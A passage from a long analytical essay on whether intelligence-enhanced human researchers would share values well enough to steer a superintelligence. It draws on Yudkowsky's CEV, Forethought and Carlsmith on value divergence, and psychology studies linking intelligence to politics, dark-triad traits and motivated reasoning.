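So CEV does not assume that everyone would converge, but Yudkowsky gives reasons to expect some agreement. People often disagree because they have made different guesses about facts or have thought badly about a problem, and more knowledge and better thinking would remove those disagreements. He also suggests that love adds up across people in a way that hatred doesn't. The wishes of Israelis and Palestinians who hate each other cancel out, while Gandhi's goodwill towards everyone reinforces Martin Luther King's.

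That last argument works best when the two sides are evenly matched. If a large majority despised a small minority, very little would cancel. Yudkowsky accepts a version of this, calling it "a real possibility" that 80% of humanity would vote to disenfranchise the other 20%. He also thinks it quite unlikely that there is a grand unifying theory of morality that everyone could discover.

### Why the enhancement plan may need more agreement than CEV

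CEV can tolerate disagreement because it checks for agreement before the AI acts. It models people inside a computer, and if their wishes diverge too widely, the AI shuts down. Augmented researchers would be living people with laboratories and colleagues. If their wishes diverged, each of them could still act, and the first to act might decide the outcome for everybody. The enhancement plan could therefore need the researchers to converge, even though CEV, by the same author, does not need humanity to.

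Enhancement would also provide only part of what CEV requires. Augmented researchers would think faster and probably know more, but CEV also depends on what people would want if they were more like the people they wished they were, and this condition strongly affects the result. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred hates Steve and has decided to kill him, but believes that hatred is never an acceptable reason to kill. The AI would disregard Fred's decision because he would repudiate it if he became the person he hopes to be. Raising Fred's IQ by 50 points would not have the same effect, since he might just use the added intelligence to plan the murder better.

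Augmented researchers might also come to want things that present-day people can't understand. In the original version of CEV, such a wish would carry less weight as a reason to act, but an augmented researcher who had one would have at least as much power as before. Yudkowsky wrote in 2004 that people who want to help a friend should not go beyond what the friend would readily agree to, because we are bad at guessing and too fond of interfering in other people's lives for their own good. If the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should not go ahead. Augmented researchers would be better at guessing, but they might be just as fond of interfering.

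He also disliked the idea of giving more weight to the wise and kind, which he thought "smacks of disenfranchisement". He argued that if our best people weren't good enough, we would have to extrapolate them further, and then we might as well extrapolate everyone. This is in tension with a plan to select a team of altruists. The two are compatible, because a team could solve the technical problem without choosing the goal, but the plan doesn't say that the team's job would end there.

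Augmenting researchers has some advantages over CEV. CEV can only run on a superintelligence that somebody has already aligned, so it can't help anyone build one, whereas augmented researchers might. They could also explain themselves to ordinary people along the way. In 2004, a reader asked Yudkowsky why humanity shouldn't improve itself instead of relying on an AI. He replied that CEV would give people a breathing space to grow up, and that there might be a better way.

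### Reasons to expect values to diverge

*Convergence and Compromise* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, considers the closely related question of whether, under reasonably good conditions, most people with power would come to an accurate view of what makes the future good and be motivated to pursue it. It concludes that they probably wouldn't, even with superintelligent advisers.

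Most people already agree that health, wealth and freedom are good, but they may not share the same basic values, because, as Forethought points out, these goods are useful for almost any purpose. A hedonist, who thinks that only pleasure matters in the end, will fund hospitals, and so will someone who thinks that what matters is getting what you want. As technology improves, they can pursue their real aims more directly, and they may stop agreeing. The hedonist's ideal might become an undifferentiated state of bliss in which people have hardly any desires left, and the other person would see little value in that.

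People also agree because others pressure them to. The Mormon Church made polygamy a defining practice but prohibited it in 1890, after heavy pressure from the US government and a divine revelation reported by the church's president. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. If outside pressure produces a lot of moral agreement, a group with much more power than its neighbours might stop conforming.

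Forethought then compares moral reflection to a walk. Two people who start at the same place and walk ten metres will still be close together, whichever directions they choose. After 100 miles, they could be very far apart. If their directions differed by only one degree, the gap would grow from 17 centimetres to almost three kilometres. Humanity has done very little moral reflection so far, so we can infer little about where people would end up from their being fairly close together now.

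The analogy assumes that nothing pulls the walkers towards the same destination. If moral reflection leads towards a truth, as arithmetic does, then people who reflected more would agree more. The analogy shows that present agreement is weak evidence of future agreement, but it isn't evidence that people would diverge.

Self-modification would widen any gaps between people. Some might stay as they are, some might enhance themselves, and others might upload their minds and alter them in many different ways. The enhancement plan would deliberately do a little of this. Two researchers who began with similar values and then received different implants would have less in common afterwards. They would also lose some of the shared biology that Yudkowsky and Soares rely on when they predict that augmented people would stay benign.

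Forethought's standard is very demanding, however, because it thinks that only a narrow range of futures would capture most of the possible value. Even small moral disagreements therefore matter a great deal. Augmented researchers could disagree about the ideal use of distant galaxies and still agree that a superintelligence shouldn't kill anyone or serve one person's ambitions. That much agreement might be enough for the plan, unless they had to give the superintelligence a complete and permanent goal. Then they would face what Forethought describes as a fork in the road, where pursuing one group's ideal future rules out the other's.

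In *An even deeper atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses Yudkowsky's reasoning about AI to challenge the assumption that humans are safe. Yudkowsky has argued that value is fragile. For example, a powerful AI that had almost all of our values but lacked boredom might repeat a single excellent experience forever, and we would regard that future as worthless. Two goals can lead to similar actions in ordinary circumstances but very different ones when pursued to the extreme. Carlsmith borrows a comparison from the blogger Scott Alexander. Several train lines around San Francisco share a route through the middle of the city, so it hardly matters which one you take there, but they end on opposite sides of the map.

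Carlsmith asks why this wouldn't also apply to differences between humans. Some of his friends would be content with endless repetition, or with wonderful experiences in a simulated world, both of which Yudkowsky gives as examples of lost value. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, and negative utilitarians, who want as little suffering as possible, have similar brains and often similar friends. But taken to the extreme, their views lead the first group to want a universe full of bliss and the second to want an empty one.

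Soares describes the first AI minds as a mess of tangled parts, whose final goals will depend on exactly how they sort out their own contradictions. Carlsmith replies that this sounds like people. Yudkowsky adds that false beliefs lead to surprises that correct them, but goals aren't corrected in the same way. This is also true of people. Carlsmith calls the claim that humans would nevertheless converge after reflection a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis".

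This is a serious problem for the enhancement plan, because its supporters' argument depends on differences in values being disastrous between humans and AI but tolerable between humans. They could be right, since humans are far more like each other than like an AI. But they would have to show that humans are similar enough, and having the same brain architecture doesn't show this.

Carlsmith thinks that a great many humans would do far better with unlimited power than an AI that cared about nothing we value, though he distrusts the exercise of asking what someone would do as dictator of the universe. People have always lived together with differing values, relying largely on checks and balances so that nobody has to find out what anyone else would do with total control. A commenter made the related point that if sharing the world with people whose values differ were so bad, ordinary population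 growth would be a disaster for everyone already here, and it plainly isn't.

The commenter's argument is reassuring only while power remains divided. Power may not be divided if one team builds the first superintelligence, so either the team members' values matter more than most people's, or someone has to keep checks on the team while it works.

Wei Dai, a long-standing contributor to LessWrong, has a more basic doubt about reflection. In his post *Morality is Scary* (2021), he argues that many people who work on alignment imagine others to be like themselves, aware that they may be confused about morality and eager to reason their way out of it. He thinks this describes only a small fraction of humanity, and that for most people morality is closely tied to competition for status within a group. If he is right, greater intelligence might help people win these competitions without making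 them more willing to question the rules.

The people who run the programme could reduce this problem by selecting candidates who have changed their moral views after hearing a good argument. But Forethought thinks that even thoughtful people may not want to follow reflection wherever it leads. Suppose you are buying your partner a birthday present, and you suspect that after countless years of reflection you could no longer justify favouring your partner over a stranger. You would probably buy the present anyway.

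### Reasons to expect values to converge

Much moral disagreement is about facts. Forethought gives the example of two people who disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. Other disputes persist because someone has reasoned badly from principles that both sides accept, and would see the mistake if it were pointed out. Augmented researchers should be good at resolving both kinds of disagreement.

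The earlier dispute over whether a superintelligence should abolish disease or mostly leave people alone could also be partly factual. The two researchers may disagree mainly about how likely an active AI is to damage things people value. Better evidence on that would bring them closer, even if one remained more cautious by temperament.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, quoted by Forethought, suggests that philosophy has progressed slowly because human brains are poorly suited to it. Our best philosophers may be like dogs walking on their hind legs, barely able to do it. If so, today's disagreements, including any that surveys find among professional philosophers, would be poor evidence about what much better thinkers would conclude. This is a fair warning, but it doesn't give a reason to expect agreement, since better thinkers might also discover new things to disagree about.

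Moral realism would give a reason to expect agreement. It holds that there are moral facts which don't depend on what anyone thinks, so good enough thinkers might discover them, as mathematicians discover theorems. Forethought agrees that convergence is more likely if realism is true, but points out that the true morality might strike most people as strange or even alien. If moral beliefs automatically motivate the people who hold them, some people would avoid learning a truth that demanded great sacrifices. If moral beliefs don't automatically motivate people, they might learn the truth and ignore it.

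The enhancement plan would face a further problem if augmented researchers discovered a strange moral truth and were moved by it. They would agree with each other but disagree with almost everyone else. Even if they were morally right, they would no longer be benign in the ordinary sense, and nobody outside the group could tell whether they had found the truth or made a shared mistake.

If realism is false, someone might still say that the right outcome is the one they would prefer after ideal reflection. People could then converge if ideal reflection led everyone to prefer the same outcome. Forethought doubts that it would, because people can choose between many ways of reflecting. They can give more weight to their first intuitions or to simple theories, and they can decide how far to move from their starting views. Even two people who ended up as classical utilitarians would still have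 to agree on exactly which experiences are best, including kinds that nobody has had yet.

The philosopher Michael Smith is much more optimistic. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), he argued that we have reason to do whatever we would want ourselves to do if we were fully rational. Being fully rational means having all the relevant true beliefs and no false ones, and reflecting until our desires form a coherent whole. He held that fully rational people would converge on the same desires about what to do in any given circumstances, and cited the tendency of moral argument to produce agreement over time as evidence. He accepted that without this convergence, there would be no moral facts of the kind he had in mind.

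David Sobel replied in *Do the Desires of Rational Agents Converge?* (1999) that Smith gave no good grounds for expecting this. The evidence from moral argument is open to other explanations. People who argue successfully usually have much in common already, and those who lose may fall silent because of social pressure. Forethought makes a similar point about moral progress. The spread of liberal values might reflect greater wisdom, but it might also reflect which countries happened to industrialise first, or the incentive for trading partners to conform.

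Even if Smith is right, his conclusion is about fully rational people. Yudkowsky and Soares want people one or two steps beyond Einstein, who could still be far from fully rational. In terms of Forethought's analogy, two walkers heading for the same mountain by different routes may move apart for most of the journey before they meet. Augmented researchers might have to decide when their views are furthest apart.

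### Agreeing only on a procedure

Supporters of the plan can answer that the researchers would only have to agree on a procedure for handing the choice of goal back to humanity. This is a better answer than predicting that they would converge on a goal. The procedure might be CEV, the long reflection described earlier, or something nobody has thought of yet. People who disagree about taxes can agree to hold an election, and researchers who disagree about the goal could likewise agree on a procedure for choosing it.

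Yudkowsky designed CEV partly for this purpose. He did not think that the people who happened to program the first superintelligence deserved more influence than anyone else, and he wanted to avoid giving people a reason to fight over its goal. He supports this with a thought experiment about al-Qaeda programmers who are clever enough to align a superintelligence and cautious enough to fear their own mistakes. They ask themselves what advice they would want an atheist American Jew to follow if he were building one. They can't usefully tell him to implement the Qur'an, because he would refuse. The best they can do is advise him to consult everybody, suitably informed, and then follow the same advice themselves.

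This is quite persuasive as advice to cautious people. Each side gives up the chance to impose its values in exchange for protection from the other's. This is also why the researchers would only need to be decent enough to keep to a fair arrangement, rather than moral geniuses.

But the choice of procedure depends on values as well. Yudkowsky says so himself: "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." The researchers would have to settle at least four questions before they could hand anything back:

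- Who counts as humanity? Yudkowsky would begin with the people alive today and let them decide whether to include chimpanzees. Someone who thinks that animals matter as much as people would object to leaving them out of that first decision.
- How should the procedure combine people's wishes? Suppose that 60 people mildly favour a proposal and ten people oppose it seven times as strongly. A majority vote passes it by 60 to 10. A procedure that counts strength of feeling rejects it by 70 to 60.
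- Which rights should be beyond the reach of any majority? Yudkowsky would not write a bill of rights into the first version, because he expected to get several of the rights wrong. A reader objected that CEV could then coerce individuals, and the two of them could not resolve it.
- How far should the procedure depart from what people want now? A devout believer might accept a procedure that made people better informed but reject one that could talk them out of their religion.

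The third question shows how a dispute about procedure can reproduce the original dispute. The reader, who was close to being a pure libertarian, wanted an AI that would never impose on anybody without consent. Yudkowsky answered that it was safer to begin with a collective procedure, because humanity could later switch to an individual one but could not go the other way. He also worried that strict individualism would abandon infants, whose own wishes at six months don't include growing up. These are reasonable arguments, but a committed libertarian would see even a temporary power to coerce everyone as the thing to avoid.

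Yudkowsky's best reply is that people have little reason to fight when they can't tell who would benefit. He admitted he didn't know whether two suitably cautious AI projects would have anything to fight over. He thought they would probably admit to each other that they didn't know either, and that as long as they didn't, they "could agree not to care". He was prepared to accept any starting procedure that produced a good place to live, even if different procedures led to different outcomes.

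Agreement on a procedure depends partly on not knowing whom it will favor, and enhancement would reduce that ignorance. Augmented researchers probably couldn't predict the result of extrapolating billions of minds. But they would be much better than we are at seeing whether a procedure would favor one side, for instance by neglecting animals or weakening religious traditions. A procedure that looked neutral to us might seem biased to them. Greater intelligence could therefore make it harder for researchers to agree on a procedure, even while helping them agree on whether a design was safe.

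I still think agreeing on a procedure is much easier than agreeing on a final goal. The researchers could leave many details open, and factions that couldn't agree might bargain. The researchers could also copy CEV's fail-safe by promising that nobody would switch on a superintelligence while a substantial group objected to the procedure. If everyone kept that promise, it would give the researchers some of the protection they otherwise lack.

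A shutdown is only safe, though, if people can wait without much risk. If the halt has a 5% chance of collapsing each year, as in the earlier illustration, it would have a 40% chance of collapsing during a ten-year deadlock over the procedure. Researchers who were confident in their own procedure could then sincerely argue that going ahead without the others was safer.

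## Correlational studies: do values and character change with intelligence?

Michael Smith expected fully rational people to converge on the same desires, while Carlsmith thought nobody had shown that they would. Ordinary people differ a good deal in intelligence, so they provide some indirect evidence. If more intelligent people were kinder, or had more similar values, psychologists should be able to see it in their data.

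Correlational studies usually report a correlation, a number between −1 and 1. If a value correlates at 0.2 with intelligence, people one standard deviation (SD) above the mean in intelligence are, on average, 0.2 SD above the mean in that value. Nobody in these studies has been enhanced, and very few are as intelligent as the plan requires, so applying the results to augmented researchers is always an extrapolation.

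### Political values

Psychologists have studied politics more than most other values. *Predicting political beliefs with polygenic scores for cognitive performance and educational attainment* (Edwards, Giannelis and colleagues, 2024) summarises two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many earlier studies. Onraet and colleagues found a correlation of −0.20 between intelligence and right-wing attitudes. The correlation was stronger for authoritarianism (−0.30) and ethnocentrism, or favouring one's own ethnic group (−0.28), and weaker for conservatism (−0.13). Jedinger and Burger found that more intelligent people were very slightly more conservative about economics (0.07).

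The result for ethnocentrism is mildly encouraging, since one fear about augmented people is that they would lose empathy for outsiders. The result for authoritarianism is less encouraging than it sounds, because the questionnaires mostly measure support for obeying authorities and following conventions. Someone who rejects obedience can still want to rule the world, and might also be less willing to take orders from the institution supervising the researchers.

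Edwards and colleagues also cite research that links intelligence to patience and to support for the free speech of groups across the political spectrum. Both would help a team whose members disagree, since they would have to be patient and tolerate each other.

### Separating genes from upbringing

None of these correlations shows that intelligence changes anyone's values. Clever children often have educated parents, who may pass on their opinions as well as their genes. Enhancement would make children more intelligent without giving them educated parents, so it matters whether the correlations come from the intelligence or from the parents.

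Comparing siblings helps because they usually share a home. If the cleverer sibling still tends to be more liberal, the shared home can't be the reason. But the reason could be something that happened to only one of them, such as an illness or an inspiring teacher.

Polygenic scores, the sums of small genetic effects described earlier, can deal with this too. A score adds each variant's effect once for each copy a person has (0, 1 or 2).

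Visscher (2022), in *Genetics of cognitive performance, education and learning*, describes genetic differences as the outcome of two lotteries. One decides who your parents are, and the other decides which of their variants you inherit. Parents also provide money, schooling and opinions, so comparisons between families mix up genes and upbringing. Full siblings have the same parents, so their genetic scores differ only because of the second lottery. Teachers and illness can't affect that lottery, so it is almost as if an experimenter had randomly assigned the variants to each sibling.

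Edwards and colleagues applied these methods to more than 300 Minnesota families, many with children adopted from South Korea. They had the children's IQ scores from about age 15 and asked them about their politics at about age 32. The adoptions helped because agencies had placed the Korean children more or less at random, so a child's genes were unrelated to the adoptive home.

The table gives the estimated shift to the left, in SDs, for each extra SD of IQ, on a scale that combines authoritarianism, egalitarianism, social liberalism and economic views.

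| What the researchers held constant | Measured IQ | IQ predicted from genes |
|---|---|---|
| Basics such as age and sex | 0.35 | 0.59 |
| Basics and family background | 0.26 | 0.54 |
| Basics, family background, education and income | 0.23 | 0.38 |

The right-hand column needs an extra step because polygenic scores predict intelligence rather weakly. In *Charting the cognitive development of children using adult 'polygenic g scores'*, Lin and Plomin (2025) followed 10,000 British children and found that such scores predicted almost none of the variation in ability in infancy and 12% by early adulthood. Edwards and colleagues therefore divided the score's effect on politics by its effect on IQ, a method geneticists call Mendelian randomisation. For example, if a score one SD higher moved politics by 0.1 SD and IQ by 0.25 SD, the estimated effect of one SD of IQ on politics would be 0.1/0.25,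 or 0.4 SD.

The genetic estimates are probably too high. With family background held constant, the study had only a 40% chance of detecting a true effect of 0.3, and small studies tend to reach statistical significance only when chance has inflated the estimate. The bottom row is also weak evidence, since neither figure was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The sibling comparison for measured IQ is more trustworthy. Ahlskog and Oskarsson got a similar result with about 700 Swedish siblings, and their estimates barely changed when they compared people within families.

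Mendelian randomisation also assumes that the variants affect politics only through intelligence. Some might affect it in another way, such as through openness to new experience, since open people may be more liberal whatever their intelligence. Edwards and colleagues note that intelligence and openness are genetically correlated, meaning that some of the same variants tend to go with both.

This makes it hard to tell what intelligence does by itself, but it matters less for predicting the results of reprogenetics. Parents who picked an embryo for its high score would also get the other effects of those variants, including any extra openness. A brain implant would bring only the effects of the added intelligence and any damage it did. Two groups of equally clever researchers could therefore end up with somewhat different values because their intelligence had been raised by different methods.

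Intelligence probably does have a modest effect of its own on political values. Edwards and colleagues warn that this doesn't mean intelligent people's political views are correct. Intelligence may help people learn the relevant facts, but it may also help them spot which beliefs carry prestige. If augmented researchers all adopted the most prestigious view of an AI design, they would agree without having learned whether the design was safe.

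### Why a shift in the average isn't agreement

If a value correlates at 0.2 with intelligence and enhancement raises a group's intelligence by 3 SDs (45 IQ points), the group's average on that value should rise by 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 SD. The average member would then hold the value more strongly than about 73% of people do today.

The members would still disagree almost as much as before. Intelligence accounts for only 0.2², or 4%, of the variation in the value. Even if enhancement made everyone in the group equally intelligent, the spread of the value would be √0.96, or about 0.98, of what it was. If enhancement raised everyone's intelligence by the same amount, the spread would not shrink. About 27% of the group would still hold the value less strongly than the average person does now.

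With a larger correlation, such as 0.35, the average would move by about one SD, but the spread would only fall to 94% of the original. Halving the spread would require a correlation of 0.87, far higher than any in the meta-analyses. Enhancement could therefore change what the typical researcher wants without making the researchers agree.

This calculation depends on several assumptions:

- The relationship is linear, so that going from an IQ of 145 to 160 changes a value as much as going from 100 to 115. If the effect levels off, the average will move less.
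- Intelligence causes the change in the value. If both come from a good education, raising intelligence with an implant might not move the value at all.
- The pattern continues beyond the range that psychologists have observed.
- People at each level of intelligence differ from each other by about the same amount. If very clever people tend to discover the same moral truth, the spread should narrow towards the top.

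The third assumption is especially doubtful because augmented people would be in an unusual social position. In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen worries that they might become overconfident from being the cleverest people around, and that others might persecute them, which might make them selfish or nihilistic. We can't learn much about this from existing correlations, because most clever people today grow up with others who can keep up with them.

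### Do very able people share the same values?

Evidence on the fourth assumption comes from the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth (SMPY), an American project that has followed more than 5,000 talented people since adolescence. In *A 20-Year Stability Analysis of the Study of Values*, Lubinski, Schmidt and Benbow (1996) gave 203 people in the top 1% of ability a questionnaire at age 13 and again 20 years later. They wanted to know how well each person's priorities had lasted and whether people had kept their positions relative to each other.

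The questionnaire covers six kinds of value: theoretical (finding the truth), economic (usefulness), political (power and influence), aesthetic (beauty), social (helping people) and religious. The difference between political and social values matters particularly for a team building a superintelligence.

Very able children don't all put the same value first. Schmidt, Lubinski and Benbow (1998), in *Validity of Assessing Educational-Vocational Preference Dimensions Among Intellectually Talented 13-Year-Olds*, gave the same questionnaire and a test of interests to 695 talented children and found meaningful differences between them. SMPY's researchers could more accurately predict what kind of degree participants would later take if they knew their values at 13 as well as their SAT scores.

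So people in the top 1%, which begins at an IQ of about 135, don't all have the same priorities. These studies don't show whether they disagree with each other less than average people do. The questionnaire also makes people trade values off against each other, so a high social score means someone puts helping people ahead of other things. It doesn't measure how much they would help anyone in absolute terms.

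SMPY's results on achievement make this diversity more important. Even within the top 1%, participants with higher test scores at 13 tended to accomplish more as adults. If this pattern continued at higher levels of intelligence, enhancement would keep making people better at pursuing their goals, but their goals would still differ.

### When intelligence pulls people apart

PsyPost's *How childhood class alters the genetic pathways of political ideology* describes research by Ahlskog that casts doubt on another assumption in the calculation of spread, that intelligence pushes everyone in the same direction. Ahlskog calculated polygenic scores for cognitive performance in Swedish twins, who had also answered more than thirty policy questions. The score's effect on economic ideology reversed depending on the twins' childhood class. According to Edwards and colleagues, the theory behind the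 research is that intelligent people are more attuned to their class's economic interests.

An effect like this could split a group even when intelligence and the value have no overall correlation. For example, two equally large groups might have the same average view on taxes, but each extra SD of intelligence moves people 0.2 SD to the left in one group and 0.2 SD to the right in the other. The effects cancel, so the correlation across the pooled groups is zero. But if both groups gained 3 SDs of intelligence, their average views would end up 1.2 SDs apart, and the overall spread of views would grow by about 15%.

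The effect of intelligence also seems to depend on time and place. Edwards and colleagues were surprised to find that more intelligent Minnesotans were more left-wing on economics, the reverse of the small correlation in the earlier meta-analysis. They suggest that intelligent people who moved left over social issues may then have adopted their new allies' economic views. Party loyalty can change minds quickly. After Richard Nixon introduced price controls, support for them among Republican activists rose from 37% to 82%.

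Edwards and colleagues acknowledge that this is only a guess about the Minnesotans. But over 90% of the variation between studies of intelligence and politics reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance, so the same enhancement might affect values differently in Sweden, China and the United States.

Upbringing would probably matter too. Edwards and colleagues cite an analysis of 12,000 pairs of twins in which genes accounted for 40% of the variation in political beliefs, the family environment for 18%, and experiences that twins don't share for 42%. The people running an enhancement programme could try to raise all the children alike, but this would affect at most the family's share of the variation and some of the unshared experiences. Raising them alike would also make them more likely to have the same blind spots.

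### Cruelty, kindness and stability

Hervey Cleckley, who wrote the first formal criteria for psychopathy, thought psychopaths were usually cleverer than average. *Psychopathy, intelligence and emotional responding in a non-forensic sample* contrasts this with later research, which has generally found only a weak association between psychopathy and intelligence.

Two meta-analyses looked at whether intelligence is related to the "dark triad" of psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism (a cold willingness to manipulate people). *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Dark Triad–Intelligence Connection* (2013) covers 48 samples and reports no consistent relationship between general mental ability and any of the three traits. It rejects both the "evil genius" hypothesis and the idea that less intelligent people manipulate others to compensate. *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad* covers 143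 studies and reaches much the same conclusion, except that it finds a small negative correlation between intelligence and the impulsive, antisocial side of psychopathy.

This supports Yudkowsky and Soares against the fear that greater intelligence makes people cruel, but it gives no reason to think enhancement would make cruel people kinder. Suppose one person in 100 is callous enough to be dangerous in charge of a superintelligence, and callousness is unrelated to intelligence. A team of 50 augmented researchers, chosen without regard to character, would have a 40% chance of including at least one such person. The project would still need to select for character.

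The small reduction in impulsiveness has both benefits and risks. Impulsive people commit more crimes, but they are also easier to catch. A callous person with more self-control might spend years earning colleagues' trust before abusing it. Many of these studies also rely on self-reports, which a clever manipulator could easily fake.

There is less evidence about kindness, which is more than the absence of dark traits. Edwards and colleagues cite a correlation between intelligence and scores on the Defining Issues Test, which asks people which considerations matter most in a moral dilemma. But the test measures moral reasoning, and people might not act on it. Laboratory games in which people can cooperate or cheat come closer to measuring behavior.

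The evidence on mental stability is slightly reassuring. Stanek and Ones (2023), in *Intelligence-Personality Relations*, combined 571 samples with a total of 403,087 people and found that general mental ability had a correlation of −0.07 with neuroticism, the tendency to experience negative emotions, and −0.14 with depression. If these patterns continued, a gain of 3 SDs would reduce neuroticism by about 0.2 SD. The harm from a badly designed implant could easily outweigh that small benefit.

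### Does strategic judgement rise with intelligence?

Even kind and stable researchers would need good judgement about which problems to work on and when to stop. A commenter on *HIA and X-risk part 2* doubted that this judgement rises much with intelligence, since so few of the roughly 11 million people with IQs above 145 work on AI risk. The commenter added that people had taken a long time to write down even very obvious strategic arguments, and that the debate over whether to build AI or enhance humans first had come very late. If judgement lags behind intelligence, enhancement could create harder strategic problems without making people much better at solving them.

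The 11 million figure assumed that the world's average IQ is 100. When another user objected, the commenter had AI models redo the estimate and got answers from 1 million to 7.5 million, depending on the assumptions.

A bigger problem is that almost nobody of any ability works on AI risk. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 people work on it seriously and half of them have IQs above 145. Using the original figure of 11 million people with IQs that high, one in 22,000 of them would work on the problem, compared with one in 16 million of everyone else. The very able would be about 700 times as likely to work on it, even though almost none of them did. The commenter's observation is therefore compatible with a strong link between intelligence and judgement, but also with a weak one, since the work is technical and employers hire clever people for it.

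The observation is much more damaging to Benson-Tilsen's hope that smarter people would warn others off AI, because that hope depends on a large proportion of them seeing the danger and speaking up. An alignment project could manage with far fewer such people, provided it could find them.

Benson-Tilsen called it a good question that he was still thinking through. He expected to conclude that enhancement would remain very valuable, but that influencing other traits, for instance through good parenting, would also be important. He thought reprogenetics might help with this too, but that it raised further problems. He also wanted enhanced children to grow up in a culture that was better at reasoning and acting together.

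He doesn't say in this reply how closely judgement is tied to intelligence, and his own post contains reasons to worry. When he sets out the case against enhancement, he writes that alignment depends more than ordinary technical work on traits that are less closely tied to IQ, including wisdom, patience, humility and the ability to find flaws in one's own ideas. If the weakest trait sets the limit, extra intelligence may add very little. He compares the danger to giving a three-year-old an adult's strength without an adult's self-control.

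His earlier argument was that some of the new geniuses would have the other qualities by luck. Whether there would be enough of them depends on how strongly those qualities correlate with intelligence. Suppose the job requires judgement as good as that of the best 1% of people today. If judgement correlates at 0.2 with intelligence, about 4% of people 3 SDs above average in intelligence would qualify. At 0.5, about 17% would. An initial group of 1,000 would contain roughly 40 or 170 suitable people, compared with ten among 1,000 people chosen at random.

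Someone would still have to pick them out, and another commenter on the post noted that nobody has a test for wisdom comparable to an IQ test and that collecting enough data to enhance it would take far too long. Without a measure, geneticists can't calculate a polygenic score for wisdom, and parents can't select embryos for it. Benson-Tilsen is interested in developing one, and he thinks better ideas combined with some extra intelligence could also make people wiser.

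## Experiments: what more reasoning does to bias, agreement and cooperation

Psychologists can test how fairly people treat evidence they would rather not believe, which is one part of wisdom, though nobody has a test for wisdom as a whole. Yudkowsky and Soares hope that augmented people would catch themselves rationalising. If reasoning ability helps people do this, the better reasoners in an experiment should be less swayed by what they want to be true.

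### Clever people and unwelcome evidence

The best-known experiment found the opposite. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, gave 1,111 American adults a small table of invented results and asked what it showed. For some people, the table was about a new skin cream. Of the patients who used it, 223 got better and 75 got worse. Of those who didn't, 107 got better and 21 got worse. The cream did harm, since 75% of the users improved, compared with 84% of the others. But at a glance it seems to work, because 223 is by far the largest number.

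Other people saw the same numbers in a table showing whether crime had gone up or down in cities that had or hadn't banned carrying concealed handguns. The researchers switched the column headings at random, so the correct answer favoured gun control for some readers and counted against it for others. They also used nine short problems to measure each person's numeracy, meaning skill with numbers and a habit of thinking carefully about them.

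Overall, 59% of answers were wrong. Numeracy helped a great deal when the table was about skin cream, and 75% of the most numerate tenth got the right answer. Only 57% of that tenth got it right when the table was about guns. Among people with low numeracy, those whose politics fitted the correct answer were 25 percentage points more likely to find it than those whose politics didn't. Among people with high numeracy, the gap was 45 points. That 20-point increase had a margin of error of 16 points, so the true increase could have been quite small.

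Kahan and colleagues attribute the pattern to selective effort. Numerate people, like everyone else, stopped after a quick look at the table if it suggested a welcome answer. They looked harder if it suggested an unwelcome one, and had the skill to find the mistake.

The same habit could divide alignment researchers. Suppose 100 test results come in on an AI design, 50 favourable and 50 unfavourable, and ten of each are mistaken. A researcher who hopes the design is safe checks only the unfavourable results, finds the ten mistakes, and counts 60 results in its favour. A colleague who fears the design checks only the favourable results and counts 40. Two less able people would have missed all the mistakes and agreed on 50. Neither able researcher would feel dishonest, because each has corrected only real errors. If they were still on good enough terms, they could resolve the disagreement by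 sharing their corrections.

Kahan and colleagues don't think this behaviour is foolish, because one person's opinion about gun control has no effect on crime, but someone whose opinion offends their peers can lose friends or even a job. An augmented researcher's position would be different, since a mistaken opinion about a superintelligence could kill everyone, including the researcher. Kahan and colleagues also stress that very few factual questions become signs of group loyalty. Americans don't divide along party lines over whether antibiotics work, for example. On this theory, greater ability would worsen a team's disagreements only if believing in a particular design had become a sign of loyalty to one side.

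### What happened when others repeated the experiment

Most later teams did not find that numeracy widens the gap. Ballarini and Sloman reported in *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"* (2017) that people's politics biased their reading of the data, but the most numerate were not the most biased. *Key Insight* (2017), a guest post on Kahan's Cultural Cognition Project website, asked whether this counted as a convincing replication. Kahan and Peters blamed the failures to replicate on small samples that didn't represent the American public.

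Persson, Andersson and colleagues (2021), in *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy*, ran a large repeat of the experiment with an analysis plan fixed in advance. They did not find good evidence for the effect. In some of their data, people favoured their own side whatever their numeracy. Where numeracy did matter, the bias appeared only among the very highest scorers. That last result is a concern for a plan about exceptional people, but it comes from a small part of the sample and doesn't match the original study, in which the bias grew steadily with numeracy.

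Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, addressed the complaint about samples by using a panel that represents the American population. They checked beforehand with one of the original researchers that the panel was good enough. Each of the 2,355 participants read a table about one of five subjects: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxes.

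People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the answer suited their politics. More numerate people were more accurate, by almost exactly the same amount whether or not the answer suited them. On gun control, the subject of the original study, the pattern leaned in the opposite direction from the original result. Bias was about 19 points in the less numerate half and about 2 in the more numerate half, although the difference could have been chance. Only taxes produced anything resembling the original result, and that could also have been chance.

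Stagnaro and colleagues list ten earlier attempts by other teams to reproduce the effect. One, in Australia, succeeded. Six failed, and three had mixed results, including the study by Persson and colleagues. The study by Stagnaro and colleagues is larger than the original and has a better sample, so it deserves more weight than a simple count of studies would give it.

It is also somewhat unclear what the bias consists of. A person who has read a lot about gun control has good reason to check a surprising table twice, and this would look just like loyalty to a party. Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, tried to separate the two in an experiment with 1,000 Americans. About half of them said what effect they expected gun control to have on crime, then read a table about it. Numeracy did not increase bias towards people's own party,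 but it did increase bias towards what they already believed. This evidence is fairly weak, because overall accuracy was about 50%, the same as guessing, and the researchers registered their hypotheses only after analysing the first 429 responses. Stagnaro and colleagues also asked about prior beliefs, and found that people leaned towards them about equally at every level of numeracy.

Even the basic partisan bias doesn't appear on every subject. For *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (2022), Maguire, Persson and colleagues gave 1,114 people similar tables about masks, lockdowns, vaccines and other aspects of the pandemic. They found that Democrats and Republicans read them equally well.

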